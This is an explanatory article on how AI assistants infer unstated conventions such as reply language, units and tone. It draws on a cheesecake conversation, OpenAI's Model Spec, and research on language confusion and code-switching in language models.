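# How AI assistants infer and keep conventions that users never state

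## What unstated conventions are and what is expected of an assistant

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which developers train first to predict the next word in a very large body of writing and then to give useful replies in conversation. People usually describe the task but not how the reply should look. They rarely specify the language, units, tone, British or American spelling, or whether they want a list or a paragraph. They still have expectations about all of these, and they notice when a reply breaks one. An *unstated convention* is an expectation about the form of replies that the user holds but hasn't put into words.

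### A conversation about a cheesecake

A home cook asks an assistant, in English, whether 1 kg of twaróg (Polish curd cheese) is enough for a sernik (a Polish cheesecake made from it) in a 24 cm tin. She adds that she likes the top to stay pale. At turn 2 (a turn is one message and its reply), she mentions that her last sernik cracked at 180 °C. Turns 3 and 4 are about śmietana (soured cream), which she measures in grams. The replies so far are a sentence or two long, and she has not complained about them. At turn 5 she pastes in a recipe of several hundred words from an American website, with cups of sugar, sticks of butter and an oven at 325°F, and asks whether it would work with twaróg. The next three turns are about substitutions. At turn 9 she writes only "and the oven?"

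A good reply would be something like "160 °C, or about 140 °C with the fan on", perhaps with a baking time. 325°F is 162.8 °C, which is too precise to set on an oven dial. Even this short reply has to follow several conventions, and the conversation contains some evidence against nearly every one of them.

| Convention | Cue | Competing cue |
|---|---|---|
| Reply in English | All her sentences are English | Polish nouns in most of her messages |
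| Keep the Polish names of ingredients | She writes "twaróg" and "śmietana" where rough English equivalents exist | "Cream cheese" and "sour cream" in the recipe |
| Temperatures in °C | 180 °C at turn 2 | 325°F in the recipe |
| Weights in grams | Grams and kilos from turn 1 | Cups and sticks |
| British spelling | "Colour" at turn 1 | American spelling in the recipe |
| Informal tone | Lower-case fragments, no greeting | None |
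| One or two sentences, no headings | A three-word question, and short replies that she accepted | The recipe's headings and numbered steps |

By turn 9, the recipe is the longest text in the conversation. It is more recent than her remark about 180 °C, and it contains the only oven temperature for this cake. A model that copies the figure will answer 325°F, which is correct but doesn't help her, because her oven dial is in Celsius and stops at 250. Replying in Polish because of the word "twaróg" would also be a mistake, as would writing four headed sections on oven technique. So would asking "Celsius or Fahrenheit?", since she settled that seven turns earlier.

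### The terms

A *cue* is anything in the conversation or its setting that is evidence of a convention. The cook's spelling is a cue, and so is the recipe, although the recipe is misleading. An assistant on a Polish supermarket's website has cues about units and currency from the setting, before the customer types anything.

A *default* is what a model does when it has no cue, or when it ignores the cues it has. If the cook had opened a fresh conversation with "how hot should the oven be for cheesecake?", the model would have had almost no cues and would have used some default, such as Fahrenheit. A model can give the same reply whether it lacked a cue or ignored one, so a single wrong answer seldom reveals which happened.

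A *locale* is the set of conventions for units, currency, dates, numbers and spelling used in a place. Software usually treats it as a single setting, chosen once. That is a problem for the cook, who uses British spelling but buys Polish groceries. The two locales differ even in the decimal sign, so one and a half kilos is 1.5 kg in Britain and 1,5 kg in Poland.

*Register* is how formal, technical or familiar a piece of language is, and it includes forms of address. Much of this is not visible in English. In Polish, an assistant writing to a woman would have to choose between the familiar *ty* and the polite *pani* in its first sentence.

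*Drift* is the gradual or sudden loss of a convention that the model was following earlier in a conversation. For example, the model has drifted if it gave temperatures in Celsius up to turn 8 and in Fahrenheit at turn 9, whether a pasted recipe or the length of the transcript caused the change. If it used Fahrenheit from the start, it never picked up the convention, and the remedy is probably different.

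Explicit instructions, preferences about content and facts about the user are easy to confuse with unstated conventions. "Use Celsius, please" is an explicit instruction. The expectation behind it may be the same as in an unstated convention, but the model doesn't have to infer it, only to comply and work out how long the instruction lasts. "Less sugar than last time" is a preference about content, because it changes the cake and not the form of the reply. Whether her oven has a fan is a fact about the user's circumstances. Such facts can serve as cues, and people often reason from them (she uses Polish words, so she lives in Poland, so she wants grams), but this reasoning is weaker than it looks, since plenty of people who say twaróg live in Chicago. The model doesn't need it in this conversation because she has used grams herself, which is better evidence than a guess about where she lives.

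### Why people leave conventions unsaid

Philosophers and psychologists of language worked on these questions long before AI assistants existed. In *Convention*, David Lewis (1969) started from coordination problems, in which each person wants to fit in with what the others do and more than one arrangement would work. A familiar example is choosing which side of the road to drive on. Another is from Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system cut off local calls after three minutes. One person had to call back while the other waited, and residents settled on the original caller doing so. Lewis defined a convention as a regularity in behaviour that almost everyone in a group conforms to, expects the others to conform to, and prefers to conform to if the others do. There must also be an alternative that people would have preferred to conform to if the others had. All this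 must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. People don't need to have agreed on a convention. Precedent is often enough, because the solution that worked last time stands out as the one to repeat.

Celsius is a convention in this sense, arbitrary but useful because people share it. The cook's expectation about the reply is slightly different, because she follows the conventions of one or more groups and assumes the assistant will too, although nothing guarantees that these conventions are common knowledge between them. The assistant has to work out which groups she belongs to, at least for oven temperatures.

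Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) explains how the cook can say so little and still be understood. Grice argued that people assume talk is cooperative and use that assumption to infer what a speaker means from what the speaker says. They expect speakers to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more, and to be truthful, relevant, clear and orderly. In Grice's example, a passer-by tells a motorist who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner. The motorist may conclude that the garage is open and has petrol to sell, because otherwise the remark would be pointless. Understanding "And the oven?" depends on the same kind of reasoning. A hearer who assumes the cook is being relevant and brief will understand that she is asking about the temperature and time for the cake under discussion, and will take her silence about units to mean that the units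 have not changed.

In such reasoning, the hearer draws on *common ground*, which the psychologist Herbert Clark developed most fully in *Using Language* (1996). It consists of the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share and take each other to share. Clark distinguishes communal common ground, which comes from belonging to the same communities (Poles, bakers, speakers of English), from personal common ground, which comes from what the two have experienced or said together. Most of what software engineers put into a locale is communal. The remark about 180 °C is personal, and when the two conflict, the personal evidence should generally take precedence because it is about this particular cook.

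In *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation* (1996), Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark tested whether speakers keep using a term after it has worked. One person described picture cards so that a partner could put matching cards in the same order. When the set contained several shoes, pairs settled on a more exact word than "shoe", such as "loafer". When a later set contained only one shoe, speakers often kept saying "loafer", although "shoe" would have been enough. If informativeness were all that mattered, as a simple reading of Grice suggests, they should have gone back to "shoe". Brennan and Clark concluded that the pair had made a *conceptual pact*, a tacit and temporary agreement on how to think of the object. The pacts were partly specific to the partner, since speakers who moved on to a new partner were less inclined to keep the over-exact term.

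The cook expects something close to this at turn 9. She and the assistant have been using Celsius and the word "twaróg" successfully, and an American recipe in the middle of the conversation is no reason to change conventions. The finding about partners also matters, because an assistant that keeps nothing from one conversation to the next is a new partner each time, while the cook may well feel that she is talking to the same one. The experiments were on pairs of people, so they are better evidence of what users will expect than of what a language model does.

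### What a model has to work with

The model's evidence about the cook's kitchen is a list of messages containing text and sometimes images or sound. Each message has a role, which in the scheme OpenAI (2025) describes is system (the company itself), developer (whoever built the application), user, assistant or tool. A system or developer message, which the user typically never sees, may state the date, the product or the customer's country. The model also receives the transcript, including its own earlier replies and whatever the user has pasted, and some products add a stored memory, made up of notes or excerpts from earlier conversations. Everything else comes from training, where the model learned which units usually follow the word "oven" in its training texts and which kinds of reply its trainers rewarded. What it learned in training remains available throughout a conversation, but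 earlier messages may not. A ChatGPT conversation may outgrow what the model can process, and the software then cuts it down, favouring the newest and most relevant parts. OpenAI notes that users may not be aware of this. In a long enough conversation, the cook's 180 °C could be cut from the model's input while still visible on her screen.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI publishes its expectations in a document called the Model Spec. The first version appeared in May 2024 and the eighth on 29 October 2026. Much of it concerns danger and honesty, but it also directly addresses what users leave unsaid.

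The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec sorts instructions into five levels of authority. Nobody can override root rules, and only OpenAI can change system rules. Developer instructions come next, then user instructions, then guidelines. A user can override a guideline without mentioning it, through "contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history". In the spec's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI wanted as many instructions as possible at this level, to avoid being paternalistic. In its own consumer products, customisation, personalisation and localisation may not override anything above a guideline, except to comply with the law.

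OpenAI has a fairly direct rule for a message like "and the oven?" When it is hard to tell a follow-up question from a change of subject, the model should presume that the earlier context still applies if that is plausible, taking into account common-sense signs such as the time between messages. An instruction lapses when a later one of equal rank contradicts it or makes it irrelevant. The pasted recipe doesn't have equal rank, since quoted text has no authority unless someone with authority grants it. Strictly, these rules are about instructions, and an oven temperature in a recipe is not an instruction. But the reasoning carries over well enough, because the cook supplied the Fahrenheit figure as material to work on, which gives the model no reason to stop using Celsius. The assistant's own earlier messages have no authority either, so the case for keeping its replies short is weaker than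 the case for keeping Celsius. The assistant started that habit, and its only support is that the cook went along with it.

An assistant is expected to follow the intent of instructions as well as their wording. It should set aside a lower-level instruction that conflicts with "either the letter or the implied intent" of a higher-level one. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that misunderstands "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate.

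A year later OpenAI reorganised the whole document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The company announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, writing that models must cope with "situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The new version keeps the provisions for unstated conventions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. Guidelines are still weak defaults that context can override. The discussion of letter and spirit is longer than before, and the model is expected to weigh other evidence of what the person wants, cover both readings of an ambiguous request where it can, and seek clarification as needed. For example, an assistant asked for an oven temperature can cover both readings by answering "160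 °C, or about 140 °C with the fan on".

OpenAI has removed most of the detailed style guidance from its Model Spec. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, the version of 18 August 2026 had a chapter on appropriate style, with entries on being warm, using Markdown (a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type) and keeping spoken replies brief and conversational. The October 2026 version has no such chapter. OpenAI explains in the opening that it deliberately leaves style, personality and many details of interaction to users' preferences.

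With most of the written style defaults withdrawn, more depends on the model reading cues correctly. Where there are no cues, the reply will follow habits that users can no longer look up. The change may still be sensible if the models have become good at inference. In 2025 OpenAI had defended written defaults with the example of whether an assistant asked for code should explain it or simply deliver it. The company argued that a model could in theory derive the answer from general principles, but that doing so on the fly was impractical and made behaviour less predictable. Mowshowitz separately complains that OpenAI classified "love humanity" as style and removed it along with the rest.

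The new version also has a section called "Consider context carefully", with rules for remembered conversations, files and tool results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the change, quotes the warning that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". A request made in one context is not a lasting preference unless the user makes it one. An inferred preference never outranks an explicit instruction of the same or a higher level. If the cook writes "give me this one in Fahrenheit, it's for my cousin in Ohio", the model should use Fahrenheit for that answer despite the inferred preference for Celsius, then go back to Celsius.

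OpenAI now wants the model to carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations so that users need not repeat themselves, 日本時事新聞 reports. The model therefore shouldn't ask trivial questions such as "Celsius or Fahrenheit?" at turn 9. But it should also keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and where something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would have serious consequences, KIberblick reports that it should disclose its assumption or ask rather than decide silently. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that pays invoices automatically stops to check when the bank details on one of them have changed. In another, a user who once asked for help in resisting impulsive orders of sweets now wants to order a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception, and both ordering straight away and flatly refusing count as violations. A wrong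 guess about oven temperature would at worst lead to another cracked sernik, so the assistant can choose a safe temperature and state its assumption that the oven has no fan. Comparing expected outcomes gives a more exact way to decide when a question is worth asking.

There are also preferences that the model should not infer. OpenAI keeps a stronger default of approaching questions objectively. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the model should not adopt one merely because it thinks they would like to hear it. The cook's spelling is good evidence of how she wants "colour" written, but the model should not use it to guess her politics and slant an answer to match. A passage that Mowshowitz reproduces warns that a model that follows instructions only literally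 fails its users in cases they did not foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. The second danger is fairly mild for conventions of form, because a wrong guess about units, for example, is visible at once and takes a few words to correct.

The document may give limited help in hard cases. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples are cases with overdetermined answers and so teach little about hard ones. The invoice with changed bank details looks like one of these examples, since any careful clerk would stop there. Turn 9 is less clear-cut because the newest evidence conflicts with the cook's own habits.

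OpenAI's models also don't do everything the company asks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new text, wording it also used in 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI published its own evaluations of compliance with the Model Spec, in which the later GPT-5 models mostly scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Newer models have since replaced them, and the scores cover the whole Model Spec, of which unstated expectations about units or tone are a small part.

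## Choosing the language of the reply

The cook never asks for replies in English, because her messages make it obvious. For most people, the language of the reply is the easiest unstated convention to infer, since someone who writes in Turkish nearly always wants an answer in Turkish. Even so, models sometimes use a language the user did not want, whether for a single word, a line or a whole reply. Researchers call this *language confusion*.

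### Messages in one language

In 2024, some widely used models often failed to reply in the right language even when the whole message was in one language. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, measured the problem with the Language Confusion Benchmark, a set of prompts covering 15 languages. In 2,600 of them, the user writes in one language and doesn't mention the language of the reply. The other 4,500 are English prompts that ask for output in another language, such as an essay in Korean. Only the first group tests an unstated convention, because the second tests whether a model follows an explicit instruction.

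The researchers ran a language identifier on every line of more than four words. The *line-level pass rate* (LPR) is the share of replies in which every line is in the right language. The *word-level pass rate* (WPR) covers only the replies that pass this first test, and gives the share of them with no stray foreign words. If R is the number of replies, L the number with a line in the wrong language, and W the number with stray words but no wrong lines, then:

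LPR = (R − L) / R

WPR = (R − L − W) / (R − L)

Suppose a model receives 100 Arabic prompts and answers one in Arabic and 99 in English. Its LPR is 1%, but its WPR is 100%, because the one Arabic reply has no stray words. Marchisio and colleagues therefore also reported the harmonic mean of the two, which here is about 2%. The word-level test is fairly crude. For languages with other scripts, it detects uncapitalised English words, but for languages that use the Latin alphabet, it detects only characters from outside that alphabet, so it misses an English word in a German sentence.

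Meta's Llama 3 70B had a line-level pass rate of 46.0% on the prompts that named no language, and 0% in Korean, mostly because it answered in English. GPT-4o scored 98.9%. Meta's next version, Llama 3.1, scored 99.0% at the same size, which suggests that most of the problem came from how Meta had trained the earlier model. The prompts that named another language were harder. The best score on them was 95.4%, by a model from Cohere, where the researchers worked.

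Since then, researchers have mostly reported lower error rates on prompts in one language. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave commercial models a translation test and counted every reply with even one character from the wrong script. Misplaced Chinese or Japanese characters appeared in 0.57% of replies from GPT-5-Chat and 2.27% from Qwen3-235B-Instruct. Misplaced Latin letters appeared in 0.67% and 5.07%, respectively. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with no misplaced Chinese or Japanese characters and misplaced Latin letters in 0.35% of replies. At 0.57%, someone who sends twenty messages a day would see a misplaced Chinese or Japanese character about every nine days, although everyday conversation is probably easier than this test.

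Small open models still mixed words from the wrong language into their replies in 2026. In *TLPO*, Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) show Llama-3.1-8B using Ukrainian words in its answer to a Korean prompt. They scored models twice, once ignoring English words and once counting them as errors, because writers in many languages use English abbreviations and technical terms. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) found moderate correlations on some tasks between a model's general ability in a language and how often it makes these errors, but no consistent relationship across tasks or models.

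### What people expect when they mix languages

Many bilingual people mix languages in a single message, which linguists call *code-switching*. An assistant then can't choose the language of its reply just by matching the message. People still have fairly regular expectations about the reply, and the cook's kitchen can illustrate three of them.

If she asks "Is 1 kg of twaróg enough for a sernik?", the reply should be in English. Two of the nouns are Polish, but the word order, the verb and the grammatical words are English, so English is what linguists call the *matrix language*. If she asks "Czy mogę użyć cream cheese zamiast twarogu?" (can I use cream cheese instead of twaróg?), the matrix language is Polish and so is the expected reply.

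Suppose a user pastes in a long Polish recipe and asks in English how long the cake has to chill. She wants the answer in English, the language of her question, even though nearly every word in the message is Polish. If she instead pastes in a Polish thank-you note to her aunt and writes "make this sound warmer", she wants the new note in Polish, because her aunt will read it. The assistant could still introduce the note with a sentence in English.

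*OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow these expectations. The researchers first examined 335 real conversations that mixed Korean and English, from a public collection of chatbot logs. Only 45, about 13%, specified the language of the reply, and many of those were requests for translation. In the other 290, the model had to infer which language to use.

Their benchmark has a simple and a complex part. For the simple part, the researchers took ordinary questions in one language and had GPT-4o replace noun phrases with their equivalents in the other, keeping the grammar of the original language. One result was "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트 before the main 운동?", where the Korean words mean "warm-up set" and "exercise". The researchers turned requests such as "write an essay" into questions because people in a pilot study disagreed about which language the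 reply should be in. The language of the word "essay" affected which language they expected the essay to be in.

The complex part pairs an instruction in one language with a text in the other. The model is expected to reply in the instruction's language when asked to explain, summarize or answer a question about the text, and in the text's language when asked to edit or continue it.

Three native English speakers and three native Korean speakers judged the prompts. All had at least a basic command of the other language. The researchers asked them to imagine that they had written each prompt, to choose the language they would expect in the reply (English, Korean or either), and to rate how bad a reply in the wrong language would be. "Critical" meant that they would reject the reply and ask again, naming the language. "Uncomfortable" meant that they would accept it but name the language from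 then on. The researchers kept only the prompts for which at least two judges agreed on the expected language, which left 537 simple prompts and 1,110 complex ones. The judges rated a wrong language as uncomfortable or critical for over 92% of the simple prompts, and at least two of them did so for over 90% of the complex templates.

Discarding the disagreements makes the scores easier to interpret, but it also removes the cases where a sensible person might hesitate, so the benchmark measures performance on fairly clear cases.

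### How well models follow these expectations

Oh and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and three open models with 32 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, EXAONE 4 and OLMo 3.1). They scored leniently, passing a reply if most of its sentences were in the expected language and allowing Korean terms in an English answer. In the editing tasks, they ignored introductory remarks such as "Here is the revised draft". Pass rates were still only 60.9–85.8% on the simple prompts and 57.9–68.0% on the complex ones.

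The researchers then ran an *oracle condition*, in which the prompt names the right language. All five models scored close to 100%, so they could write in the expected language, and their failures came from inferring the wrong one.

On simple prompts, the models often answered in Korean when the matrix language was English, and this accounted for nearly all their errors. When the matrix language was Korean, they answered in Korean more than 99% of the time. The researchers also tested English sentences with Chinese and Indonesian words inserted, and found the same bias away from English.

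| Model | Korean words inserted | Chinese words inserted | Indonesian words inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.7% | 36.5% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.4% | 8.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75.2% | 79.4% | 44.4% |
| EXAONE 4 | 52.3% | 67.7% | 68.0% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 57.4% | 32.5% | 31.5% |

The figures are the percentages of English sentences that each model answered in English. When the sentences contained Chinese insertions, GPT-5.1 answered only 8.8% of them in English, but it scored 99.25% when Chinese was the expected language. An unfamiliar script can't fully explain the results, because Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet. Nobody independently checked which language people would expect for the Chinese and Indonesian prompts, so those two columns rest on the assumption that the matrix-language rule applies there too.

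Oh and colleagues found that, in English sentences with Korean insertions, the models responded to two superficial cues rather than to the grammar. The larger the share of Korean characters in the prompt, the more likely a reply in Korean. A Korean reply was also more likely when the last word was Korean, even if it belonged to a short inserted phrase, while the first word had no comparable effect. On this evidence, "Is 1 kg of twaróg enough for a sernik?" is more likely to get a Polish reply than "For a sernik, is 1 kg of twaróg enough?", although no reader would expect the reply language to differ.

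Having the models choose a language before answering didn't reliably help, and most did worse on the simple prompts. On average, over 92% of the final replies were in the language the model had chosen, so the mistake was usually in the choice. The effect of writing the rule into the system prompt varied widely between models. On English sentences with Korean insertions, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 21.7% to 96.5% and GPT-5.1 from 24.4% to 41.5%, while Qwen 2.5 fell from 75.2% to 26.0%, and to 2.7% with four worked examples added. A developer can't assume that a sensible instruction about language will work on a given model without testing it.

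Training after the initial next-word stage may partly explain the tendency to answer in Korean. In the Qwen and OLMo families, versions tuned on human preferences answered in Korean more often than the untuned base models, including when English was the right choice. A small amount of further training on mixed-language examples reduced this tendency in OLMo 3.1, so it doesn't seem to be fixed.

#### Wrong from the start, or a stray intrusion

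A reply entirely in Korean and an English reply with one Russian word in it are both examples of language confusion, but they are different failures. On the English sentences, the errors in OLA were mostly replies that began in the wrong language and almost never switched to the right one, because the model had misjudged what the user wanted. On the Korean sentences, the overall language was nearly always right, but text from unrelated languages appeared partway through. On average, 5.37% of replies contained a sentence-level intrusion and 2.54% a character-level one. In one reply, OLMo 3.1 wrote the Korean word for "colonialism" partly in Cyrillic letters, which still gave roughly the right pronunciation.

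When a model switches language by mistake, a word in the right language is usually among its likeliest options. Models write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from candidates with different probabilities. Zhang and colleagues examined the points where Qwen3-8B made this mistake and found that a token in the right language was among the top three candidates 99.29% of the time. But the wrong-language token was the most probable candidate 56.74% of the time, so always taking the top candidate would not have prevented most of these errors.

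They also found a reason why some languages intrude more than others. A model scores each candidate by comparing its current internal state, a list of numbers h, with a list e stored for that token:

score = length of h × length of e × cos(angle between h and e)

The length of h is the same for every candidate, so a token with a long vector e can score highest even if it points in a slightly worse direction. Tokens from languages with a lot of training data tend to have longer vectors. In Qwen3-8B, 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens were among the 5% of the vocabulary with the longest vectors, compared with 0.14% of tokens from less common languages. As the researchers acknowledge, vector length can't explain mix-ups between English and Chinese, because tokens in both languages have long vectors. Banning foreign words can't fix intrusions either, because a Chinese programmer wants code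 in Latin letters and the cook wants to keep the word "twaróg".

#### When the message is not enough

The three expectations are based only on the message, but the best language can also depend on who wrote it. A Korean speaker with limited English may write a mostly English question and still find a long explanation easier to follow in Korean. This makes the models' lean away from English in OLA more understandable, since many people who put Korean words into English sentences do speak Korean better. The replies were still errors, because the models had no information about the writer and the judges expected English.

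Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?*, tested whether models can learn which language to reply in from earlier turns. In their benchmark, PULSE, the same question mixing two languages follows different invented conversations. In each conversation, the user reveals a first language and one of three levels of ability in the second, for example by asking for simpler explanations or failing to understand an idiom. If the user has limited or working ability in the second language, a reply passes if its matrix language is the user's first language. If the user has native-level ability in both, the reply should use the matrix language of the question.

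The two open models examined closely, EXAONE-3.5-7.8B and Qwen-3.5-9B, mostly followed the latest question and largely ignored the history. EXAONE passed 2.0% of the time on Korean-framed general questions from English speakers who knew limited Korean. GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer and larger model, passed 63.2% overall when it had to infer the user's background, even though its prompt contained the rule for choosing a language. That is slightly below the roughly two thirds that a model would pass by always following the latest question, which is right for every native-level user and for half of the others. GPT-5.6 Terra passed 78.2% when given the user's profile, so poor inference explains only some of its failures.

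The standard is also less certain than OLA's. When 25 Korean–English bilinguals, all with Korean as their first language, chose suitable replies for the profiles, 70.6% of their choices met the criterion, rising to 81.4% for users with limited ability in the second language. There may be no single right answer for a fluent bilingual, and following the language of the latest message seems a reasonable default. If earlier turns show that a user struggles in one of the languages, a model should give that more weight than the grammar of one question.

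PULSE and OLA also report different model behavior. The open models in PULSE generally replied in English when English was the matrix language of the question, while those in OLA often did not. The two studies tested different models, and PULSE put a conversation before each question, while OLA used single messages. Either difference could have affected the results, and neither study separates their effects.

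### Where the choice happens inside a model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers that represent the text so far. Researchers can look at the intermediate layers to see when the output language is settled. One method, the *logit lens*, converts the numbers at a given layer into words, as if the model had stopped there.

*LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) used this method and found three phases. In the early layers, the model's representations of sentences with the same meaning in different languages become more alike. In the middle layers they stay very similar, and the model does most of the processing for the task. In the late layers they separate again as the model produces words in a particular language. In Qwen-3-32B, the intermediate words were mainly English whatever the language of the prompt, and words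 in the target language became more common only after layer 55.

Many errors also occur in the late stage. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) compared correct and confused replies from Llama 3 8B. Words of the target language overtook English in the last few layers when the reply was correct, but not when it was confused. When the researchers replaced only the first wrong-language token with the one that a multilingual version of the model would have produced, the average line-level pass rate rose from 36.5% to 68.9%.

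These studies mostly observe the model's internal activity. Changing that activity and measuring the effect gives stronger evidence about causes. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) switched off components for one language in the late layers and added those for another, which made words in the second language much more likely.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, designed an experiment to separate the choice of language from the content. They took sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. During a bad translation, they replaced the model's internal state at the end of the prompt with the state from the good translation of the same sentence, one layer at a time. As a control, they inserted the state from a good translation of an unrelated sentence.

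When the good translation was into English, both kinds of replacement switched the output of Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, to English at around layers 15 and 16. The content of the sentence made no difference at those layers, so the replacement carried a general signal for English. At layer 17, the state from the matching sentence began to improve the translation, while the unrelated one made it worse. In a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy with the matching state similarly rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with the unrelated state stayed near chance. Other target languages generally emerged only at about layers 22 to 24. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order at different depths, with a more gradual change in Llama.

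The evidence is too narrow to show that these models "think in English" and translate at the end. Qian and Scherrer changed only the state at the last token of the prompt, and a signal could also be present elsewhere. They used models without chat training, and their prompts named the target language, so the experiment shows much more about how a model carries out a choice of language than about how it infers one.

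An internal preference for English also can't by itself explain the results in OLA, where chat models leaned away from English. The late layers determine the final output, and later training can push them toward English or away from it. The two kinds of test may even define errors differently. When Tamo and colleagues put the instructions in English and the question in another language, Qwen-3-32B replied in the question's language only 8.35% of the time on one test of general knowledge, down from 45.17% when both were in that language. Its accuracy rose from 51.77% to about 60.5%. Tamo and colleagues count an English reply here as a failure, but under the expectations in OLA, someone who gives instructions in English and asks about foreign material often wants an answer in English.

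### Reasoning in one language and answering in another

Many models write a *reasoning trace*, a passage of working, before the final answer, and the two can be in different languages. *HealMed* (2026) examined replies to medical questions from the model HuatuoGPT-o1-72B. The trace was mainly in Chinese in all 15 Chinese cases and mainly in Japanese in 7 of the 9 Japanese cases, but mainly in English in all 7 Thai cases. These samples are small, but larger tests show the same kind of split.

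In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) gave models mathematics problems in eight languages, at four levels of difficulty, and told them to reason and answer in the language of the problem. They scored the language of the reasoning and the language of the final answer separately. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking never reasoned in Arabic, but its final answers were in the right language at least 90% of the time in each of the eight languages, even on the hardest problems, so a user who read only the answers would usually see the convention kept.

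Other models stopped both reasoning and answering in the user's language as the problems became harder. On Bengali problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reasoned in Bengali 97.9% of the time at the lowest difficulty level and 1.6% at the next. The share of answers in Bengali fell from 98.1% to 0.5%. Accuracy rose slightly, from 47.5% to 50.9%, although the problems were harder. On Swahili problems, the model switched languages in the same way, and accuracy rose from 4.5% to 35.7%. Switching probably helped because the model solves problems better in languages it handles well.

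This creates a trade-off in training. Zhang and colleagues point out that rewarding only correct answers gives the model an incentive to mix languages. One compromise is to let the model reason in English and answer in the user's language. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) tried this with Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems of medium difficulty. Accuracy was 48.0% for Swahili and 46.4% for Telugu, compared with 4.8% and 8.0% when the model reasoned in those languages, and 53.6% when everything was in English. But the model often failed to switch back from English, and only 29.6% of the Swahili outputs and 21.6% of the Telugu outputs fully kept to the target language.

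Developers can control the language of the trace more directly by starting it with a phrase in the target language. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) notes that this reliably keeps traces from leaving the prompt's language, which they can do even when the instructions forbid it. Because forcing the language lowers accuracy, a developer should probably do so only for users who have a reason to read the trace, such as a student checking the steps of a proof. Most people who ask a question in Telugu need only the answer in Telugu, so the model can reason in whatever language produces the most accurate answer.

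### When the developer and the user want different languages

An assistant inside a product gets evidence about which language to use from the developer as well as the user. Suppose the cook is using the assistant on a Polish supermarket's website. The developer may have written "reply only in Polish", which is an instruction. The website may be in Polish, which is a cue about its customers in general. Or the developer may have written the system prompt in Polish because the developer is Polish, which is almost no evidence of which language the cook prefers. In the last two cases, her English messages are much better evidence, and the assistant should answer in English.

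The language of the system prompt may still affect the language of the reply. *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (2025) describes tutors that were supposed to speak Spanish but had English system prompts, and suggests that this may be why Gemma and Llama tended to switch to English. The English prompts can't explain why Qwen occasionally produced Chinese, and the study did not compare prompts in different languages, so the effect remains a plausible guess. Writing the system prompt in the product's language would be an easy precaution.

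An explicit restriction is harder to handle. Under OpenAI's ranking, a developer's instruction outranks a user's, and a shop may have good reasons to require one language, such as staff who have to check the conversations. *OctoBench* (2026), a test of coding assistants, includes a case where the system prompt demands English only, but the user asks for Chinese and says they cannot read English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the ranking, explaining the rule and offering simpler wording, but all in English. MiniMax-M2.1 switched to Chinese at once and never mentioned the rule. One sentence in Chinese saying that only English is available would technically have broken the rule, but it would probably have served the developer better than either reply.

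Models don't always follow the ranking, or any consistent policy. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) describes a model that received conflicting language instructions for a blog post about Japan. It wrote in French when the system prompt required French and the user required English. When these were swapped, it began with a long passage in French and then drifted into English. Both replies started in French regardless of who had asked for it, though two prompts are too few to establish a pattern.

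Developers can also instruct the assistant to reply in the user's language. In *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), a study of students in Curaçao who use four languages, the system prompt instructed the chatbot to open in English, identify the language of the latest message before every reply, and answer entirely in that language. The chatbot had to switch languages without comment and treat a switch to English like any other. This suits people who change language from one message to the next. The instruction is less clear for a sentence that mixes two languages, or for an English question about a pasted Polish recipe, where most of the latest message is in Polish. Under a better rule, the chatbot would ignore pasted text when identifying the user's language, and answer a mixed sentence in the language that supplies its grammar.

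The supermarket's assistant should also be careful about inferring her country from her English. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) warns that inferring a user's country from their language can lead to advice about the wrong country's rules.

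## Choosing units, spelling and local rules

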